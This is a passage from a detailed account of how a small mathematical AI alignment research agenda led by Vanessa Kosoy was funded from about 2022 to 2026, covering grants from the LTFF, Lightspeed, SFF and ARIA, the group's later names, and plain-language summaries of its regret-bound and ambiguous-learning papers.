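An entry needed either a new and difficult theorem or a new, unexpected definition with a range of natural properties. Kosoy listed several of the agenda's own results as examples of work that would have qualified when it was new, including a definition from the original infra-Bayesian posts together with the theorems proved about it. She would pick three finalists, and four judges would each score every finalist from 0 to 4. A winner needed at least 12 of the 16 possible points. ALTER's staff, grantees and board members could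 not enter, which ruled out Kosoy and the mathematician ALTER had hired to work with her.

ALTER promised the prize money but didn't say which donor had provided it. The SFF grant is the most likely source, because ALTER was still offering the prize in 2023, when it could not use its FTX funds. ALTER did not have to pay, because the only submission Kosoy received wasn't good enough to win.

The result is some evidence for Kosoy's view that qualified people are scarcer than problems to work on. One reader replied to the announcement that they would have liked to enter but were far from good enough. The terms may also have put off qualified people. An entrant could spend most of a year learning the subject and proving a theorem, with no salary or promised supervision, and receive nothing. Someone capable of that could usually find a paid research position.

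Kosoy offered to comment on well-written proposals, and she and Appel often answered technical questions on a chat server that serious entrants could ask to join. But she considered the lack of formal mentoring an advantage of the competition, because it would identify researchers who could work with little guidance. ALTER's experience with its first hire suggested otherwise. By the end of 2023, Kosoy was preparing to mentor participants in MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced ones, and ALTER had collected more than 100 responses from people interested in mathematical alignment.

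## 2023: a Lightspeed grant and a second salary grant

After FTX collapsed, the winner of a donor lottery promised to pay for one researcher to work with Kosoy. Two larger grants followed in 2023. The LTFF gave Kosoy another $100,000 towards her own salary, and Lightspeed Grants, a new programme funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, awarded ALTER $316,900, all of it for learning-theoretic and mathematical alignment research. FTX had given ALTER slightly more, $320,000, but for its general operations.

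### Half of Kosoy's salary

The LTFF's grant, from January 2023, covered half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, at $50,000 a year. MIRI was to pay the other half, so her full stipend was about $100,000 a year. This is the first clear indication of what MIRI paid her.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave no term for its first $100,000, so it is unclear whether her yearly rate changed. If that grant had to last the 26 months or so until the second, it came to roughly $46,000 a year, which suggests that the fund was renewing a similar arrangement.

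Before the renewal, at the end of 2022, the LTFF had raised its standard for grants because less money was available for work on the long-term future. By the fund's own ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard.

Oliver Habryka again wrote the case for the grant, and he still relied mostly on other people's opinions. He had engaged relatively little with the core of the agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply. His best guess was that Kosoy's work would expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence, which would help other researchers choose between approaches to alignment, but he warned that he didn't much trust this prediction. He also recalled judging the grant before Filan's interview with Kosoy, which came out in March 2021, so he may have been remembering his evaluation of the first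 grant. It isn't clear whether he collected new references for the second.

Kosoy's pay was modest by the fund's standards. Her full stipend was less than half the $220,000 that the LTFF approved at around the same time for a year of work by Alexander Turner, another alignment researcher, though the comparison is rough because salaries differ between countries. Habryka usually started from what a grantee could earn in industry, subtracted 30%, and added an allowance for the taxes and insurance that self-employed people pay themselves.

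### What Kosoy wanted more people to do

The LTFF's grant paid for Kosoy's time but left her without money for a larger team. In the spring of 2023, shortly before Lightspeed opened for applications, she published her status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. In it, she said she planned to put considerable effort into recruiting researchers over the following years, and she set out 18 directions for them to work on.

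The results so far were mostly foundational, such as the rule for updating sets of probabilities and the treatment of problems like Newcomb's. Kosoy acknowledged that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent updating rule, though she and Appel had expressed theirs in different mathematics.

The closest thing to a usable guarantee was a regret analysis for bandits, which Kosoy was still preparing as a paper. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a payoff, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next. The bet against the dealer with two coins is close to this. Most real decisions do change what happens next, so one of the first tasks on Kosoy's list was to extend the analysis to full reinforcement learning.

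Another job was to find a better language for describing the world to a learning algorithm. Standard algorithms treat each possible state of the world separately, so the time and data they need grow with the number of states. A world of 20 objects, each with 10 possible states, has 10<sup>20</sup> states, far too many to learn one at a time. People cope because they know the world has parts and most parts have little to do with each other. Kosoy had a simple language for describing such worlds, and the best policy for a world described in it can be computed in a reasonable time. Nobody had yet proved regret bounds for an agent that has to learn such a world from experience.

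Several research directions concerned interactions between agents. In the simplest case, two exact copies of a program play the same game repeatedly, with no randomness. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4. The copies always make the same move, so each sees only payoffs of 3 and 1 and learns to cooperate, even though defecting is the rational choice in ordinary game theory. Kosoy wanted to know how far this result holds when the agents are only similar, or when they have different goals.

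To handle traps, she proposed starting with a few actions known to be safe and using them to discover others. Other researchers could work on measuring how much a system behaves like an agent and on inferring its goals from its behavior. An AI would need to do both to learn what its user wants.

The status report supports Kosoy's claim that newcomers would find well-defined problems, and so do her later corrections to it. One conjecture about inferring an agent's goals was false as she had stated it, so it was precise enough to refute. She also discovered that other researchers had already studied one of her proposed models under a different name, and that Dylan Foster and colleagues had made significant progress on another of her questions. A small group can easily miss results like these, and a colleague trained in learning theory might have caught them. But they also show that university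 researchers were solving some of the agenda's problems without any money from alignment donors. Kosoy gave lower priority to topics that academia already covered well.

### How Lightspeed Grants worked

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, ran Lightspeed, and Habryka led the effort. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023), he wrote that existing funders often took months to reply and that donors sometimes waited to see whether somebody else would pay first. He wanted the application to take an hour or two. Applicants could ask for $5,000 to $5 million, and the round had a budget of $5 million.

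Habryka promised most applicants an answer within 60 days. Those who needed money urgently could ask for an answer within 14 days from a separate group who could make grants immediately. On 29 July, more than three weeks after the deadline, over 200 applicants who had chosen to be considered for both quick and regular grants learned by email that the time for quick grants was over. They could expect a decision around 14 August and payment by the end of that month.

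Lightspeed was in effect an offshoot of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), with the same main funder and a version of SFF's method for dividing money among applicants. It had about five evaluators of its own, and a computer program prevented them from paying for the same thing twice. For instance, if four evaluators each wanted to give a project the same $1,000, each paid $250 and had $750 left for their next choice.

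Lightcone and the funders chose the evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for how many applicants and referees they knew. The evaluators didn't have to be experts in the applicants' subjects, which would have been impractical in a round that ranged from mathematics to vaccines. They probably had to judge Kosoy's agenda much as Habryka had, from references and her general reputation. They also didn't have to agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says its version of the method tends to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and Lightspeed's was similar enough that one strong supporter may have been sufficient.

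Even so, ALTER's $316,900 was the third-largest award listed in the first of Lightspeed's two tranches, behind only those to the alignment research group Orthogonal and the safety organization FAR AI. The listed first-tranche awards add up to about $5.7 million, so ALTER received between 5% and 6% of that money.

### Who paid the other $23,000

The two programmes awarded ALTER $339,900, but sources differ on the last $23,000. According to the *ALTER Israel end of 2023 update*, $316,900 came from Lightspeed and the rest from SFF. The EA Forum entry on ALTER gives the same split, listing $423,000 from SFF (the $400,000 grant of 2022 plus the $23,000), but Manheim edited that entry, so it isn't independent confirmation.

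The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists the grants differently. Its table for the second half of 2023 puts ALTER's whole $339,900 in the column for money Tallinn gave through Lightspeed and shows zero in the column for money he gave through SFF. According to a footnote, the smaller figure beside each Lightspeed total is the first tranche and the difference is the second, so ALTER's tranches were $316,900 and $23,000.

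The two programmes are easy to confuse because they ran at the same time and had many of the same applicants, and SFF published both sets of results together. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and SFF's recommenders then took them into account so that nobody received too much. SFF's table is the better evidence for which programme recommended the money, because SFF was reporting its own grants and the footnote is explicit. Tallinn was the funder under either account.

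The sources also differ on what the money was for. SFF's table lists ALTER's whole award as general support, as it does for most of the organizations. ALTER said that the $316,900 was specifically for learning-theoretic work, and that the $23,000 was for general expenses first and then for learning theory. ALTER is more likely to be right, since it had to follow the conditions and had no obvious reason to invent a restriction on its own spending.

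The restriction meant that Kosoy's agenda, which had no guaranteed share of the $400,000 from 2022, now had most of the new money, and ALTER had little for anything else. At ALTER's earlier budget of about $288,000 a year, $23,000 would last roughly a month. In December 2023 it expected to have enough cash for its core operations through 2024, but nothing for new projects outside learning theory. Six months later, ALTER (2024) described its core work for the year as not fully funded and said that a consulting contract with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had greatly improved its finances.

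### An American employer

Few mathematicians can do this work, and they might live anywhere. The project under AshGro let Kosoy and Manheim pay researchers outside Israel without founding another charity. AshGro already had experience with this kind of work. SFF also lists it as the charity that received grants for Orthogonal and for Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training.

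ALTER said it used the American project to hire abroad. The arrangement probably had other advantages. Foreign money could reach the researchers without passing through ALTER's Israeli bank. American donors could also deduct gifts to an American charity from their taxes, which they generally cannot do with direct gifts to an Israeli one.

According to the donation page *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, Kosoy managed the research and advised the project's two employees, Szucs and Appel, while Manheim handled operations. LTER was legally independent of ALTER, but Kosoy and Manheim were central to both.

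ALTER noted that Appel joined while MIRI was moving away from mathematical work on AI safety. It didn't say whether MIRI had been supporting Appel. MIRI's change of direction was potentially more serious for Kosoy, since MIRI was supposed to pay half of her stipend until the end of 2024. No public record shows whether MIRI paid its full share.

It is also unclear how much of the Lightspeed grant reached the American project. In December 2023, months after Lightspeed had expected to send out its money, ALTER was still considering whether to ask Lightcone to direct part of the grant to that project, so at least some of it had presumably not been paid yet. Szucs's and Appel's salaries are not public either. If each cost as much as Kosoy's stipend, the whole $316,900 would have paid both for about 19 months, before AshGro's fee and other overheads.

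The early results were mixed. By mid-2024, Szucs had published an article that used infra-Bayesian physicalism to interpret quantum mechanics. Kosoy's MATS students had written about bargaining between infra-Bayesian agents and about how to account for computing time in one of her proposed languages. ALTER nevertheless reported that the half-year had produced promising directions but no further concrete outputs. Szucs later turned to agents whose goals concern things they can't observe, and Appel made the main progress on regret bounds. By then ALTER was applying to other organizations for more money for Kosoy's agenda.

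## 2024 to 2025: a British government contract and the first formal papers

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, chose ALTER as one of 22 groups it would fund to work on the mathematics behind its Safeguarded AI programme. There is no public figure for how much ALTER received. By August 2026, ARIA listed the project as closed. The award came while the group was moving from forum posts to formal papers. Kosoy finished a thesis in May 2024, and two papers that followed in 2025 list ARIA among their funders.

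### What ARIA wanted to build

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by davidad, launched Safeguarded AI to let people use powerful AI systems without having to trust them. A team would write a mathematical model of the part of the world that matters for a task, such as an electricity grid, and state which outcomes are unacceptable. An AI system would then produce a controller for the grid, along with a proof that the controller avoids those outcomes in the model. Other software could check the proof efficiently. Kosoy also hopes to prove that an AI system is safe inside a model of its surroundings. But ARIA wanted people to write the model, at first with little help from AI, whereas Kosoy mostly studies agents that learn about their environment from experience.

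ARIA published *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals for the programme's theory stage (TA1.1), on 11 April. ARIA wanted languages that could describe systems as different as power lines, epidemics and the movement of goods, and combine small models into large ones. Changing one part of a model should require only small changes to the proofs. The intended product was a dissertation-length definition of these languages. ARIA began with the theory because most of its plan depended on it working.

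ARIA argued that people sometimes know too little to justify even a single probability. It wanted a model to cover a class of probability distributions, and it would count a system as safe only if the risk of harm stayed below an agreed limit under every distribution in it. Suppose a controller causes a blackout on 0.1% of calm days and 0.4% of stormy days, and the limit is 0.2%. If engineers assume that 10% of days are stormy, the risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.4% = 0.13%, and the controller passes. If they know only that at most half of all days are stormy, they have to check the worst case, which is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 0.4% = 0.25%, and the controller fails.

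An infra-Bayesian agent does the same kind of calculation when it values a bet at its lowest expected payoff. ARIA described credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions, as an elegant baseline for combining chance with uncertainty that has no known probability, and it listed imprecise probability among the approaches it welcomed. Kosoy and Appel had been working with such sets since 2020. Their work offered less on how to write models down, combine them and track changes, but ARIA didn't expect any one group to solve the whole problem. An applicant only had to show that its part could plausibly turn out to be critical.

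### "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety"

Kosoy led the project, titled "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". The page on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* theory projects lists Manheim as a member of her team at ALTER, along with Appel and Szucs from its American sister project. The stated goal was a formal theory that would help ensure AI systems work safely and reliably, including those at least as intelligent as people. ARIA's description names two topics, infra-Bayesian regret bounds and ambiguous online learning, in which a learner works with hypotheses that are only partly specified.

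ARIA mainly funds people in Britain, and most of the other projects were at British universities. Foreign applicants had to explain how their work would benefit the UK. Under ARIA's procedure, expert reviewers from inside and outside the agency assessed each proposal, and the programme director led the selection. They could probably judge the mathematics better than Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund, who had relied on references. But they were putting together a portfolio of approaches, so the award shows that they thought Kosoy's group could contribute something useful to ARIA's programme, not that they endorsed her whole agenda.

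ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. Splitting that maximum equally among the 22 projects it eventually listed gives about £159,000 each, but ALTER's award could have been quite different. The listed teams ranged from one independent researcher to nine people at Oxford, and ALTER's had four. ARIA may also have increased the budget when it took on more projects than planned.

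The call's deadline was 28 May 2024. ARIA planned to inform applicants on 10 July, sign agreements within eight weeks and fund the projects until September 2025 at the latest. If it kept to this schedule, the group had roughly a year of funding. Although ARIA has referred to its "contracts" with the theory groups, it expected to use its standard grant agreement for these awards. The groups had to report on progress and costs every quarter, meet the other teams and publish their results under open licences. ARIA also planned to survey all the groups confidentially twice a year on how useful they found one another's work.

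### Why the project closed

In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* site listed Kosoy's project and six other theory projects as closed, and the remaining 15 as active. ARIA gave no dates or reasons, but the seven closed projects probably ended with the first phase. ARIA had originally planned a second phase from September 2025 to September 2026, with an estimated budget of £1.9 million, and groups that wanted to continue had to submit new proposals. One of the active projects, led by Alex Kavvos at the University of Bristol, had a new title, perhaps because he had submitted a new proposal.

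It isn't known whether ALTER applied for the second phase. ARIA wanted that phase to focus on one coherent solution, which may have suited Kosoy's group less than the open-ended first year. A regret bound shows how well an agent can learn, but it doesn't give engineers a language for writing models. ARIA had not given up on imprecise probability, since Sam Staton's group at Oxford, which planned to study it, was still active.

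The closure is not evidence that the project failed. By the end of June 2025, Kosoy's group had produced a paper on each of the two topics in ARIA's description, and the other closed projects included work at Edinburgh, Oxford and University College London.

In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would develop AI systems able to use the new mathematical tools, and decided to expand the tools instead. According to the *Safeguarded AI* programme page, general-purpose AI had advanced faster than ARIA had projected, so it no longer made sense to build specialised systems. ARIA then cancelled a planned funding round for uses such as energy networks and made cybersecurity the main application. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded him as director.

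These changes probably did not cause ALTER's project to close. ARIA had planned to decide on the second phase in March 2025, well before the change of direction. When it announced the new director, it also said that the existing theory and tooling groups would keep the same contracts and funding.

ARIA is now less likely to fund the agenda again, because a small group that proves theorems about learning would be an unlikely applicant for the work it now supports. The agency published a revised plan in May 2026 and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, an average of £2.75 million each. It opened another call on 4 September 2026, with a first cut-off on 31 October. According to the funding page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate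 partner will try to break what they build.

### A thesis about bandits

In 2023, Kosoy was still preparing her regret analysis for bandits, problems in which a learner's choices don't change the situation it faces next. She completed it as a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, under the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz. The thesis is dated 10 May 2024, less than three weeks before ARIA's deadline, so ARIA can't have paid for it. But it gave the group a recent result on one of the topics in its project.

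*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) includes the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. People in one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. The average number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The simplest bandit algorithms assume that each setting of the lights has a fixed average result, which is false here. Others let the results change from day to day but, with infinitely many settings, they need the results to depend on the setting in a regular way. That may be false too, because drivers might suddenly change their plans once a red light exceeds a certain length.

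Kosoy's learner assumes that each setting comes with a fixed but unknown set of probability distributions, and that anything in the set may happen on a given day. Suppose one setting makes beach drivers wait 10 seconds on average and cinema drivers 30, and another makes everyone wait 20. If everyone goes to the cinema, the first setting costs 30 seconds per driver, so the second has the better guarantee. The learner's benchmark is the best guarantee that any setting offers. Over N rounds, its regret is

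N · max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>ζ ∈ H(x)</sub> E<sub>ζ</sub>[r] − min<sub>ν</sub> E<sub>ν</sub>[r<sub>1</sub> + … + r<sub>N</sub>]

Here x is an action, H(x) is the set of distributions that the true hypothesis allows after that action, and r is the reward. The symbol ν stands for any way the environment might choose distributions from those sets each round. The first term is what the learner could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start, and the second is what it earns in the worst case.

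The learning algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what happens under that hypothesis. It keeps a list of hypotheses that still fit the data and picks the one with the best guarantee. It then repeats the best action for that hypothesis until the average outcome allows it to narrow the list substantially. The algorithm does well during this time if the hypothesis is right, and it switches to another if the hypothesis proves wrong enough to hurt its results.

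Her main theorem covers cases in which linear equations with a limited number of unknown parameters define the sets. The traffic example qualifies, because the average numbers of beach and cinema trips add up to an unknown constant. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, regret is at most

R · S<sup>−1</sup> · D<sub>Z</sub><sup>2</sup> · D<sub>W</sub><sup>5/6</sup> · √N + D<sub>Z</sub><sup>2</sup> · C

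D<sub>Z</sub> is roughly the number of unknown parameters and D<sub>W</sub> the number of equations. R and S describe the geometry of the hypotheses, and C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound, so the city can choose from infinitely many light settings. But doubling the number of unknown parameters quadruples the bound.

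The restriction to equations matters because the coin example that introduced infra-Bayesianism used inequalities. The player knew only that the chance of heads lay between two values. Kosoy found that when each hypothesis is an inequality about the average reward and the learner observes nothing else, good regret bounds are often impossible even in simple cases. The theorem also covers only bandits, and she hoped later work would extend the theory to reinforcement learning.

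### A general theory of regret

Appel and Kosoy took that step in a paper they announced on 10 April 2025, while ARIA was funding them. They started from a theory by Dylan Foster and colleagues. Kosoy had already acknowledged, in a correction to her status report, that these researchers had made progress on one of her questions. A learner's action can be useful by earning a reward or by revealing which hypothesis is true. An action is dangerous if it earns little and gives the same result whether the learner's current beliefs are right or wrong. The decision-estimation coefficient, a number in Foster's theory, measures how much a learner can lose in this way even when it chooses its actions as well as possible.

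In the version by Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, each hypothesis assigns a convex set of distributions to each action. Their main upper bound on regret after T rounds is

Regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here dec is the new coefficient, and ε is roughly how much a hypothesis can differ from the learner's current estimate before the learner can tell them apart. β limits the total inaccuracy of the estimates, and α limits the total amount by which they overstate the learner's rewards. Both limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem therefore splits the problem into showing that the coefficient is small for the environments of interest, and then finding a way of making estimates that keeps α and β small.

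In the ordinary theory, accurate estimates can't stay too optimistic for long, but they can when hypotheses are sets. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an action gives a reward of at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction never conflicts with the hypothesis, but after 1,000 rounds the learner has overestimated its total reward by 100.

Appel and Kosoy solved this with an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who reliably makes money if the hypothesis is true and the learner's estimates are far from it. Another bettor makes money when the estimates are too optimistic. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can win more than all the money in the market, so neither kind of error can accumulate indefinitely. For a finite number of hypotheses, |H|, the inaccuracy term β is at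 most ln(2|H|/δ). With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, that is about 12.2, and doubling the number of hypotheses adds about 0.7.

They also proved a lower bound on regret. It doesn't match the upper bound, but together the two show which problems allow a learner's regret to grow more slowly than some power of T below 1. The algorithm achieves this when the coefficient falls at least as fast as some power of ε and good enough estimates are available, while no algorithm can if the coefficient falls more slowly than every power of ε.

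For the bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the new theory gives a bound proportional to the number of unknown parameters instead of its square. The paper also covers reinforcement learning over many separate episodes. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, regret after T episodes is at most about H · √(S<sup>3</sup>AT), again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T<sup>2/3</sup>, which is 10,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T.

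However, the new bound grows much faster with the number of states, so the improvement takes many episodes to appear. If both bounds use the same reward scale, and constant and logarithmic factors are ignored, the new bound is lower only when T is greater than S<sup>7</sup>A. With 10 states and 2 actions, that means more than 20 million episodes.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound. Their result limits how much experience the learner needs but doesn't show that a computer could do the calculations in a reasonable time. The theorem also doesn't deal with traps, or irreversible actions, because every episode starts afresh and a mistake in one can't ruin the next.

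### Moran's group and ambiguous predictions

By June 2025, Kosoy had joined Shay Moran's group at the Technion for her doctorate, which connected the agenda with learning theorists outside the alignment field. Moran had co-written papers on learners that may predict several labels at once and on hypotheses that leave some cases undefined. Both ideas are close to Kosoy's idea of a partial hypothesis.

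On 25 June, Kosoy announced a paper that combines the two ideas. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns the syntax of a file in order to compress it. If a Python file begins with "2==", the next symbol might be "3" or "x", but it can't be "#". The learner predicts a set of symbols. Suppose that "3" and "x" are the only legal choices and that "3" comes next. The prediction {3, x} is correct. The prediction {x} is overconfident because it leaves out the symbol that appeared. The prediction {3, #} is underconfident because it includes a symbol that could never have appeared. In symbols, a prediction α is correct when

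y ∈ α ⊆ h\*(x)

where x is the file so far, y is the next symbol and h\*(x) is the set of legal symbols. The learner sees y but never the full set h\*(x), so it can be underconfident without noticing.

In ordinary online learning, if the true rule is among the learner's hypotheses, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that ambiguous learning with a finite number of labels has exactly one more possibility, which is growth like √N, apart from logarithmic factors. She also showed that the exact number is M\*(N) = AL(H, N), where AL(H, N) is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force within N rounds. She calculates it by drawing the possible sequences of questions and answers as a tree.

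One of her examples shows where the square root comes from. Each numbered box contains a 0 or a 1, which may change between looks, except that one unknown box always contains a 1. Suppose an opponent shows the learner 100 boxes, 100 times each, or 10,000 rounds in all. The opponent puts a 1 in each box until the learner predicts {1} for it, and then puts in a 0. If the learner tries {1} at least once on every box, it makes 100 overconfident mistakes. If it never tries {1} on some box, that box may be the one that always contains a 1, and then all 100 predictions for it were underconfident. Either way, the opponent can force at least 100 mistakes, the square root of 10,000.

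The learner can come close to this limit. For each box, it can predict {0, 1} until it has seen a 1 there 100 times and never a 0, then switch to {1}, and go back to {0, 1} if a 0 appears. At most 100 boxes can reach the switch within 10,000 rounds, so the learner makes at most 100 overconfident mistakes. It also makes at most 100 underconfident mistakes, all on the special box, so it makes at most 200 in total.

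The problem resembles an older one called apple tasting, in which the learner finds out the true answer only when it predicts "yes", as a taster must bite into an apple to learn whether it is good. Kosoy proved that every apple-tasting problem corresponds to an ambiguous learning problem with the same number of mistakes. Moran had suggested that she look into apple tasting, and also suggested a technique for extending results from finite to infinite sets of hypotheses. The small group working on the agenda had lacked this kind of specialist help.

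The paper covers a simplified version of what infra-Bayesianism needs. Its hypotheses are sets of possible labels, without probabilities, and one of the hypotheses has to be true. That requirement is easier to meet when hypotheses can be partial. For instance, a hypothesis about how a car moves can leave the driver's choices open. Kosoy left the case where no hypothesis is true for later, and reported that the standard methods didn't seem to work there.

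Both papers from 2025 credit MIRI, the Effective Ventures Foundation USA, ARIA and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation as funders. Effective Ventures was for years the legal home of EA Funds, so the credit to it probably refers to Kosoy's grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. The credit to the Survival and Flourishing Corporation presumably refers to money that came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Lightspeed. The acknowledgments confirm that MIRI helped pay for this research even though it was moving away from mathematical work. They don't show how much it paid or when it stopped.

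## 2025 to 2026: CORAL, an unfunded Manifund appeal and the present budget

By 2025 Kosoy's group had taken the name Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). She posted an appeal on Manifund, a website where anyone can fund charitable projects, for money to hire a third researcher alongside herself and Appel. It raised nothing. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the year before the appeal. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $140,000 for CORAL, enough for about four months at that rate.

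### One group with several names

CORAL appears to be the latest name for the American project that Kosoy and Manheim set up under AshGro, since that charity receives SFF's money for CORAL. Manheim called the project ALTER-US in 2024, and it is listed as the *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* on one donation page and as the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* on another. The last name has the same acronym as the Israeli charity, which could easily confuse donors. A gift to the Israeli charity might pay for its iodized salt campaign, while the American project exists only to support researchers in learning-theoretic alignment.

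Kosoy is both research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER, so the two organizations remain close. AshGro, CORAL's fiscal sponsor, typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, depending partly on the project's size and number of employees. At those rates, a $100,000 grant would leave $90,000 to $95,000 for the research.

In the Manifund appeal, Kosoy named only herself and Appel as the team, so Gergely Szucs had presumably left by then. She listed three main areas of research. The first, compositional learning theory, studies how an algorithm can take advantage of the world being made of parts. For instance, if 20 objects each have 10 possible states and don't affect one another, the learner has to learn about only 20 × 10 = 200 object states instead of 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. Kosoy thinks the theory may also explain why deep learning works as well as it does on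 new data.

The second area is metacognitive agents, which can reason about their own thinking. Such an agent might be unsure of a large sum it hasn't finished calculating, even though the answer is fixed, and would have to decide whether finishing is worth the time. Kosoy expects this theory to help with traps (irreversible actions) and to give a formal account of how an AI could repeatedly improve itself.

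The third area, multi-agency, concerns non-realizability in games, which game theorists call the grain of truth problem. Suppose two players each consider every strategy that a small computer can run. Working out the best response to them may take a bigger computer, so each player may end up with a strategy that the other never considered. Kosoy hopes to avoid the problem with infra-Bayesianism's partial hypotheses.

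### The appeal on Manifund

Anyone can post a public proposal on Manifund and set the minimum amount the project needs. Donors' offers take effect only if together they reach that minimum before the deadline; otherwise, the donors keep their money. Manifund also gives budgets to regrantors, who can fund proposals on their own judgement. One person's support may therefore be enough, as with the FTX regrant that paid for Kosoy's first hire in 2022.

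Kosoy planned to find and train a new researcher and then write papers with them. She warned that she might not find anyone good enough and that the research direction they chose could be largely unsuccessful. Manifund lists the proposal as not funded, with $0 raised and no comments. Someone may still have offered a small amount, since offers lapse when a proposal doesn't reach its minimum funding.

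Kosoy most likely posted the appeal in 2025, judging by its list of recent funders. The list includes both ARIA, which didn't plan to choose its theory projects until July 2024, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose two-year grant to Kosoy was due to run out around the start of 2025. If the LTFF didn't renew the grant, any 12-month period in which both funders paid must have ended between the second half of 2024 and early 2026.

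The amount she asked for is also unclear. Paying a researcher the same stipend as Kosoy, about $100,000 a year, would have required roughly $105,000 to $111,000 including AshGro's fee, plus employment costs and travel. That would have been a large sum for one Manifund regrantor or a handful of small donors, although larger funders often give much more to a single project.

The proposal gave newcomers little basis for judging it. Kosoy hadn't chosen a candidate, and she summarized the team's record as "much relevant research over the years" without naming a result. A regrantor who already admired her work might not have needed more, but anyone else would have had to read difficult papers or find people who could assess them. An appeal for a particular mathematician, with a sample of that person's work, would have been easier to evaluate.

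She also looked for newcomers by asking on LessWrong in February 2025 whether people would be interested in a mentorship programme for the agenda. She has since closed the call. Mentoring could have let her assess people's work before offering them a job, a step ALTER had learned to value after its disappointing first hire.

The group lost a chance to grow when the appeal failed, but the money was not for Kosoy's or Appel's existing work. The failure also does not show what donors thought of the agenda as a whole, because many may never have seen the proposal, and those who did could have doubted the hiring plan more than the mathematics.

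AshGro received a grant of $144,650 from Manifold for Charity, the legal entity behind Manifund, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro*, a profile built from charity records. Cause IQ added the grant in November 2024 but didn't say which project it was for. AshGro also sponsors other projects, including AI Safety Camp and Catalyze Impact, so the payment is not evidence of support for Kosoy's group. Kosoy didn't include Manifund among the sources of her $400,000. No known Manifund grant went to Kosoy, Appel, ALTER or CORAL.

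### Who paid the $400,000

Manifund's application form asked Kosoy how much she had raised in the past 12 months, and she replied with what the group had spent, $400,000. Some of that money could have come from earlier grants, and her answer doesn't show how much was left. She named five sources: ARIA, a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures, the LTFF, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and SFF.

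MIRI and the LTFF paid Kosoy directly. In 2023 they agreed to contribute $50,000 a year each to her stipend. If both did so for the whole year, they paid $100,000 and the group received the other $300,000 from ARIA, the lottery and SFF. If the LTFF's grant ended partway through the year, those three covered more. How much each of the three gave is not public.

The lottery money probably came from the winner who promised in 2023 to replace the FTX funding for a researcher. The winner of a donor lottery recommends where the pool should go, and the charity that runs the lottery makes the payment. This would explain why Kosoy named Effective Ventures and not the winner, whose identity and contribution remain private. The acknowledgements of Effective Ventures Foundation USA in the group's 2025 papers may therefore refer to the lottery money as well as to LTFF grants.

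A lottery can't provide steady income because the winner controls only the pool from that draw. Once that money runs out, the group has to find another donor, even if the winner is happy with the results.

MIRI's contribution is more surprising, because in 2024 the institute shifted its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication. Its place on Kosoy's list indicates that it kept supporting her after the change. MIRI may simply have been honouring its commitment to pay half her stipend until the end of 2024, and there is no public record of a later agreement. Kosoy's current forum profile mentions CORAL, ALTER and the Technion but no longer names MIRI or the LTFF as supporters. That is weak evidence that the payments have stopped, since she may only have shortened the profile.

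The group therefore couldn't count on the same five sources for another year. ARIA's project has closed, the LTFF's grant term has ended and the lottery money was finite. MIRI may have met its last known commitment. Only SFF is known to have made a newer award.

### What SFF recommended in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists separate awards for CORAL and ALTER, both funded by Jaan Tallinn. CORAL's $140,000 included $50,000 that SFF had awarded early as a speculation grant, so the full round added $90,000. A speculation grant gives an applicant some money before the recommenders finish their work. SFF subtracts it from the final award, but the applicant keeps all of it even if the final award is smaller.

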